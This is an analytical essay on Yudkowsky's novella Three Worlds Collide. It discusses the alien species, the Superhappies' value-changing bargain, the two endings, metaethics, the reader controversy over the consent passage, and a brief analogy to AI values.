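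In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), Yudkowsky states that the Babyeaters' children are sentient when the adults eat them, and that "preteens" would have been a better translation than "babies". Summaries of the story disagree on this point, and an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography wrongly describes the victims as infants who are not yet sentient. The mistake may come from a later chapter, in which another species proposes that the Babyeaters eat their young before they become sentient.

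The crew's Xenopsychologist, a specialist in alien minds, explains how the practice evolved. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time, as many fish do. They took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young together in a pen but couldn't grow enough food for them all.

A calculation that isn't in the story shows why Babyeater parents didn't have fewer children. Suppose ten couples share a pen with enough food to raise ten children, and each couple puts in a hundred. Each can expect one survivor. A couple that puts in two hundred can expect about 1.8. Couples that have fewer children than their neighbors leave fewer descendants, so the pen fills with more children than the food can support. The tribe does better if the adults kill most of them early and give the rest more food and attention, but every parent is tempted to spare its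 own, and the Babyeaters treated those who did as traitors.

Honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe all evolved from the emotions that enforced the killing, so the Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy". When technology later made it possible to have only one child each, the Babyeaters refused. They love their children, and they think the noblest thing a parent can do is overcome that love.

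Some of the crew want to destroy the alien ship at once and return with an army to rescue the children. The ship's Master of Fandom, who has been reading Babyeater fiction, asks what would happen when the children grew up. If humans altered them to be able to have only one child, the altered children would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies. The Confessor stops the argument because the Pilot, who wants the war, has not said what he would do after winning it.

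Akon also refuses to fire because the Babyeaters have left their shields down and have not attacked, even though they now know enough to realise that humans don't eat children. He sees this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack. Cooperation is easy to recommend when you wish the other side well, but Akon has to decide whether to cooperate with aliens whose way of life he thinks is an atrocity.

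### What the Superhappies offer

A third ship arrives, far more advanced than the other two. Its crew's species uses the same chemistry for genes and thoughts, so they share thoughts and feelings by having sex. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and unhappy love among themselves. Their name translates as the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People, or Superhappies for short. They feel others' suffering so strongly that learning about the Babyeaters disables nearly the whole crew. The Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, an officer who can function in emergencies, takes command.

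She is also distressed by humans, who still let their children feel pain. Akon replies that people have chosen this. She points out that the children haven't, because a child in pain doesn't think about what the pain means and only wants it to stop. She then proposes that all three species change their values until each finds the others tolerable.

| Species | What it must change | What it gains | What happens if it refuses |
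|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | They eat their young only before the young become conscious, and lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | The unconscious young can still run, scream and object, and the other two species start eating infants too | The Superhappies change them by force |
| Humans | They lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and have extra infants, most of whom they eat before the infants become conscious | The Superhappies acquire a sense of humour and make art that humans like, and humans gain the Superhappies' way of sharing minds | Force, as far as the crew can tell |
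| Superhappies | They start eating infants before the infants become conscious, and learn to want more complex pleasures, if their total pleasure doesn't fall much | Two other species stop suffering, and the Superhappies can share minds with humans | They are strong enough to keep their own values, but would go on feeling the others' pain |

A reader of Peter Watts's *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), a blog post recommending the story, asked why the Superhappies would adopt a practice that had horrified them. Another commenter answered that they would eat only young that had no experiences. The children's suffering horrifies the Superhappies, but they have no objection to the eating itself.

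### Why a fair bargain can be monstrous

The proposal looks fair because everyone changes and everyone receives compensation. Akon suspects that the Superhappies would have offered the same terms if they had been the weakest of the three. His own crew's best plan for the Babyeaters was much harsher, and nobody had thought of compensating them. The crew would have altered the children's minds, sterilised the adults, and imprisoned or killed those who resisted, leaving a few alive in prison to preserve their culture.

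But the Superhappies' trade would change the values of everyone who takes part. In an ordinary trade, such as a baker swapping bread for a fisherman's catch, both sides keep their values and can judge afterwards whether the swap was good. Humans who had gone through the change would be delighted with it, but they would be judging it by values acquired in the deal. Akon would never have chosen those values, which include regarding the eating of infants as good.

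How fair the offer is also depends on what you compare it with. Suppose that Akon, by his present values, rates being left alone at 100, the Superhappies' offer at 40, and the same changes by force with no compensation at 20. The offer is better than force but much worse than being left alone. Since the Superhappies never offer to leave humanity alone, their compensation makes up for only part of a loss that they will cause in any case.

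The compensation may also be worth less to humans than the Superhappies think. One reader of *Interlude with the Confessor*, the novella's fourth chapter, didn't see why anyone would make large concessions to give the Superhappies romance among themselves. Humans mainly wanted them not to interfere.

Another reader suggested a fairer procedure, at least for the Babyeaters. The Superhappies had designed an offer that they accepted and the Babyeaters rejected. The reader thought they should also have worked out what the Babyeaters would have accepted, so that the two sides could bargain between the two proposals. In the story, the Lady 3rd asks Akon whether he is allied with the Babyeaters. He says no without thinking, and the Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship, which had held its fire. She explains that her species had promised it nothing and that children would die during any delay.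 Both statements are true, but the Babyeaters had shown more restraint towards the humans than the Superhappies showed towards the Babyeaters.

### Two endings

Before Akon answers, the ship's Engineer reveals that he has learned from the Babyeaters' scientific data that a single ship can make a star explode, which destroys the star's starlines. Human physicists had evidently discovered this long ago and hidden it by publishing a false value for a physical constant. If the crew blew up the star they were orbiting, they would die, but the Superhappies could no longer reach humanity.

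Akon points out that the Superhappies could no longer reach the Babyeaters either, so the children would go on dying in their parents' stomachs indefinitely. He thinks the bargain would make humans a little less than human, but that they would still have art, stories and love. He tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept. The Pilot lunges at him, and the Confessor, standing behind his target, draws a stunner. Yudkowsky wrote two endings that differ in whom the Confessor stuns.

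In the first, the "Normal Ending", the Confessor evidently stuns the Pilot, and the bargain goes ahead. A few weeks later, Superhappy ships arrive above Earth. The ships are now beautiful to human eyes, because the Superhappies have already started changing their own tastes as they promised. A quarter of the *Impossible*'s crew have killed themselves. Akon thinks the proportion is probably higher on Earth, where many parents have killed their children too. The government has hidden this from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop it. Akon, weeping and afraid, steps into the capsule that will take him to be changed, and pinches his arm to feel pain one last time. The chapter ends, "And he lived happily ever after."

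In the second, the "True Ending", the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits that Akon was sane, but says Akon was also an honest man who would have kept his word. The Confessor breaks his own oath by taking command and sends the ship back to Huygens to blow up that star instead. Destroying Huygens, the humans' link to the nova, protects the rest of humanity and still lets the Superhappies reach the Babyeaters and save the children.

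About fifteen billion people live at Huygens. The crew warn them that the starline to Earth will fail in three hours and forty-one minutes, which isn't long enough to evacuate even a tenth of the children. The planet's President demands nine hours, enough to get everyone out, and threatens to destroy the ship if it acts sooner. Her Confessor stuns her. The star explodes, killing the crew and nearly everyone else in the system, including children on ships that left slightly too late.

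The President wasn't obviously unreasonable. The story doesn't give humanity's total population, but suppose 1.5 trillion people lived elsewhere. If becoming what the Superhappies want is as bad as death, waiting five more hours to save fifteen billion people is worth it only if the Superhappies have less than a 1% chance of arriving in that time. If it is a tenth as bad, she could accept a risk up to 10%. Her Confessor estimates neither the chance nor the harm. In the first ending, however, a Superhappy ambassador arrives soon after the *Impossible* gets home, so the danger was probably real.

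### What each species means by "good"

Meeting two species so confident in their own values makes Akon wonder whether humanity took a wrong turn. The Confessor tells him that he has no more reason to worry than before, because neither species is asking what the *right* thing is, whatever word the translation program uses. The Babyeaters want to do the baby-eating thing, and the Superhappies want to do the super happy thing.

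The German word *Gift* means "poison", so a German who says that a bottle contains *Gift* and an English speaker who says that it doesn't contain a gift can both be correct. Yudkowsky thinks "good" works similarly across species. When humans use it, it refers to many things, such as life, happiness, fairness and freedom, together with the standards people use to revise the list. The Babyeater word refers to something else. A Babyeater who uses that word to praise the killing may be saying something true, but isn't saying that the killing is good.

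Alien disagreement isn't evidence of a human mistake, because the aliens are answering a different question. If ten doctors reject your diagnosis, you should worry, but not if they are describing a different patient. Humans and Babyeaters are still in conflict, just as two people can fight over a field without disagreeing about any fact.

The story also explains why argument fails. The Babyeaters send the humans a long, careful treatise in favour of eating children, arguing that having many young and killing most of them speeds up evolution and helps a species survive. The Pilot asks whether they have ever tried having thousands of young instead of hundreds, to speed it up further. They easily could have, but never did. The Xenopsychologist observes that they were eating babies millions of years before they knew about evolution, so the argument can't be their reason. Akon, who had thought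 of writing to them in the same spirit, realises that his arguments would have fared no better.

But an argument can sometimes change minds, even across species, if it appeals to something the listener already values. The Lady 3rd's point about children in pain troubles Akon because he too wants children's pain to stop, and he wonders why human doctors only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger. The Babyeaters also changed their own views. They had always exterminated groups that disagreed with them, but they stopped fighting wars after they accepted the idea of a reasonable mistake. In their last war, though, the scientists killed everyone who rejected science.

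A relativist might say that the Babyeaters' practice is right for them and wrong for us. The Master of Fandom begins to say something like this, and another officer slaps him. The simplest objection is that the Babyeaters don't all agree, since the children run away, and they greatly outnumber the adults. A relativist can reply that adults set a society's standards, but then has to explain why the children's wishes don't count.

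The first ending is a better test of relativism. After the change, humans will think it good to eat infants. If right and wrong depend on a society's current standards, eating infants will then be right. Yudkowsky would say that it will be no better than before, and that people will only have started using the word "good" for something else. A subtler relativist could agree, by holding that each speaker's moral words refer to that speaker's own standards. That view is very close to Yudkowsky's, and I think much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call his view relativism.

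A moral realist holds that the same moral truths apply to every rational being, so the Babyeaters are mistaken and not just different. One LessWrong commenter defended a version of this view, arguing that nobody has any reason to want to eat babies for its own sake, so beings who want this are unreasonable even if no argument could persuade them. This fits how the disagreement feels to those involved. The Babyeaters evidently thought they were disagreeing with humans too, or they wouldn't have sent arguments from supposedly universal principles.

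The realist still has to explain why the Babyeaters are unreasonable, since they know all the facts about their children's pain and otherwise reason well enough to travel between stars. Realism also gives humans less comfort than they might expect, because if there is one moral truth for everybody, the Superhappies may be the species that has found it. On Yudkowsky's view, humans can also be wrong if they don't think carefully enough about what they value, but not merely because aliens value something else.

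Watts, a science-fiction novelist who admired the story's biology and ideas, recommended it before the later chapters appeared, so his post doesn't cover the endings. The moral debate took place in the comments. One commenter, DB Ellis, proposed judging each species from the viewpoint of a fully informed, impartial observer who understood from the inside what everyone's life was like. He concluded that the Babyeaters were wrong, while humans and Superhappies had roughly equally good values. Watts was suspicious of calling one kind of suffering mild and another extreme. He argued that two bowls of rice a day would delight a starving man and make Bill Gates miserable, and that treating your own expectations as the universal standard had rarely ended well.

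Ellis replied that he was asking people to set their own expectations aside, and suggested making adult Babyeaters feel exactly what the children feel. He admitted this might not work. The adults already love the children, and they admire the sacrifice because it is terrible. A Babyeater who had felt all the pain might conclude that the sacrifice was even nobler than it had thought. Full information would settle the question only if everyone who had it responded the same way, and the story gives reasons to doubt that they would.

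### The passage about sexual consent

The theory relies on humans sharing a meaning of "good", but in the same conversation the Confessor reveals how much human values can differ. He is over five hundred years old and remembers the twenty-first century. When younger generations legalised rape, he and others of his age thought the future had gone wrong and nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon regards the old laws as prudish and can't imagine what harm they prevented.

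This passage dominated the comments on the chapter. One woman wished Yudkowsky had thought about how men use rape to torture and dominate women before presenting its legalisation as a sign of a well-adjusted future. Another reader predicted the example would upset many women too much for them to treat it as a thought experiment, while most men in the audience would be able to discuss it calmly. He doubted a male writer would choose an example that worked the other way round.

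Yudkowsky replied that he imagined the boundaries of consent as "redrawn in different places", not eliminated. In Akon's society, "no" would still mean "no" about some things, and sex against someone's will would not carry the threat of injury or death. He compared its effect to having a naked photograph of yourself posted online. He added that he hadn't put any of this in the story, so readers could interpret the passage for themselves. He also admitted that he had secretly wanted to see how readers would react to an idea he planned to use in another story.

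His reply explains what he had in mind but doesn't answer the complaint about what he wrote. He used the word "rape" and gave readers almost nothing to help them reinterpret it. Some of them defended the passage as a deliberate horror, an example of human values that had already changed and a warning about what the Superhappies would do to the rest. On that reading, the passage damages the Confessor's theory. If his generation and Akon's mean different things by "right", Akon's people are almost aliens to him, and it is unclear whose values the True Ending saves. Yudkowsky could answer that the two generations would agree if they reflected for long enough, but the story doesn't show this. In 2013 a reader called Edmund asked, in the only comment on MinibearRex's repost of the chapter, whether Yudkowsky's thinking about consent had changed.

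### What the aliens show about AI

Yudkowsky left AI out of the story, so the aliens are relevant to it only by analogy. They show that a mind can be intelligent, honest and kind, and still want something people would regard as a catastrophe. Akon complains that all three species have sympathy and a sense of fairness, and asks why that isn't enough. Less than two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had suggested that humans might befriend aliens who shared only a few of our most important qualities. The story makes this seem less likely, though the Confessor is glad that the Superhappies, at least, are not hateful to humans.

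The story doesn't show that such minds are common, and in the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a reader called Carl argued that the Babyeaters' evolution was implausible. He reasoned that parents could evidently recognise their own children, since the tribe punished those who favoured them. Separate pens, in which each family fed its own young, would therefore have evolved more easily than strict, even-handed killing. He thought very improbable beings made poor warnings about human values.

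Yudkowsky answered that he had needed baby-eating aliens, "wrote the bottom line first", and then worked out an explanation. He thought the result was consistent with evolutionary biology, and pointed out that selection between groups had produced cannibalism in a laboratory experiment. This argues that the Babyeaters are possible, but Carl was asking whether they were probable. A story whose author decided the aliens' values in advance can't show how often powerful minds will have terrible values.

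An AI would also differ from these aliens in ways that could make it more or less dangerous. An AI that learned from human writing might share more of our concerns than aliens that evolved around another star. But the Babyeaters and the Superhappies evolved among their own kind and had reasons to keep promises and care about their companions. A paperclip maximizer would have no such history, and nothing in its goal would lead it to change its own values for the sake of weaker species, as the Superhappies do for humans and the Babyeaters.

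### Readers who preferred the first ending

According to *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the storytelling wiki All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions to the story is that Akon was right to accept. The essay attributes this to how Yudkowsky designed the Superhappies. If the story was meant to warn against a life of mere pleasure, the essay argues, its aliens should do nothing but sit around being happy. Instead they have friends, create things, explore the universe and lead the other species in science. The essay adapts John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied into the question of why anyone would choose to be Socrates dissatisfied over Archimedes satisfied.

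This is a strong objection to reading the story as a warning about pleasure. But the Superhappies offer to want more complex pleasures only if their total pleasure doesn't fall much, which suggests that they care less about complexity than about the amount of pleasure. They may explore and make friends mainly because they enjoy it. The bargain would also end every human sorrow, including kinds some people would choose to keep, such as grief for a husband. The message the Pilot adds to the ship's final report, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!", expresses that choice better than any of the crew's arguments.

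Other readers thought changing isn't so terrible. One pointed out that a person of twenty-five is very different from the five-year-old they once were, and had no objection to eating meat that had never belonged to a conscious being. The comparison with growing up helps only in part, because children grow up by a process they share with everyone they know, while the Superhappies would choose the direction of change for everybody. Yudkowsky remarked that he had made the Superhappies as nice as an alien species could be while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values, and that some readers had come to agree with them. He wondered how that would turn out in real life.

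Some readers doubted that sacrificing Huygens would work, because the Superhappies might find another route to humanity. Yudkowsky thought this extremely unlikely, since more than a billion starlines leave the Sun alone and where they lead is unrelated to distance in ordinary space. He added that the Superhappies could expand very quickly, but it wasn't clear that they were. A reader answered that rapid growth soon overcomes small probabilities. If each newly explored system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to humans, and the number explored doubles every year, the Superhappies should expect to find humanity in about forty years. In that case, the deaths of fifteen billion people would only have delayed contact.

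The first ending may still be the deadlier one. A quarter of the *Impossible*'s crew killed themselves. If a quarter of humanity did the same, the suicides would outnumber the fifteen billion dead of Huygens as long as there were more than sixty billion people in all, which seems likely because Huygens is only one of many colonies. Akon did not account for these deaths when he accepted the offer. A reader who would still choose his ending has to accept them, or believe that humans would have despaired less than they do in Yudkowsky's story.
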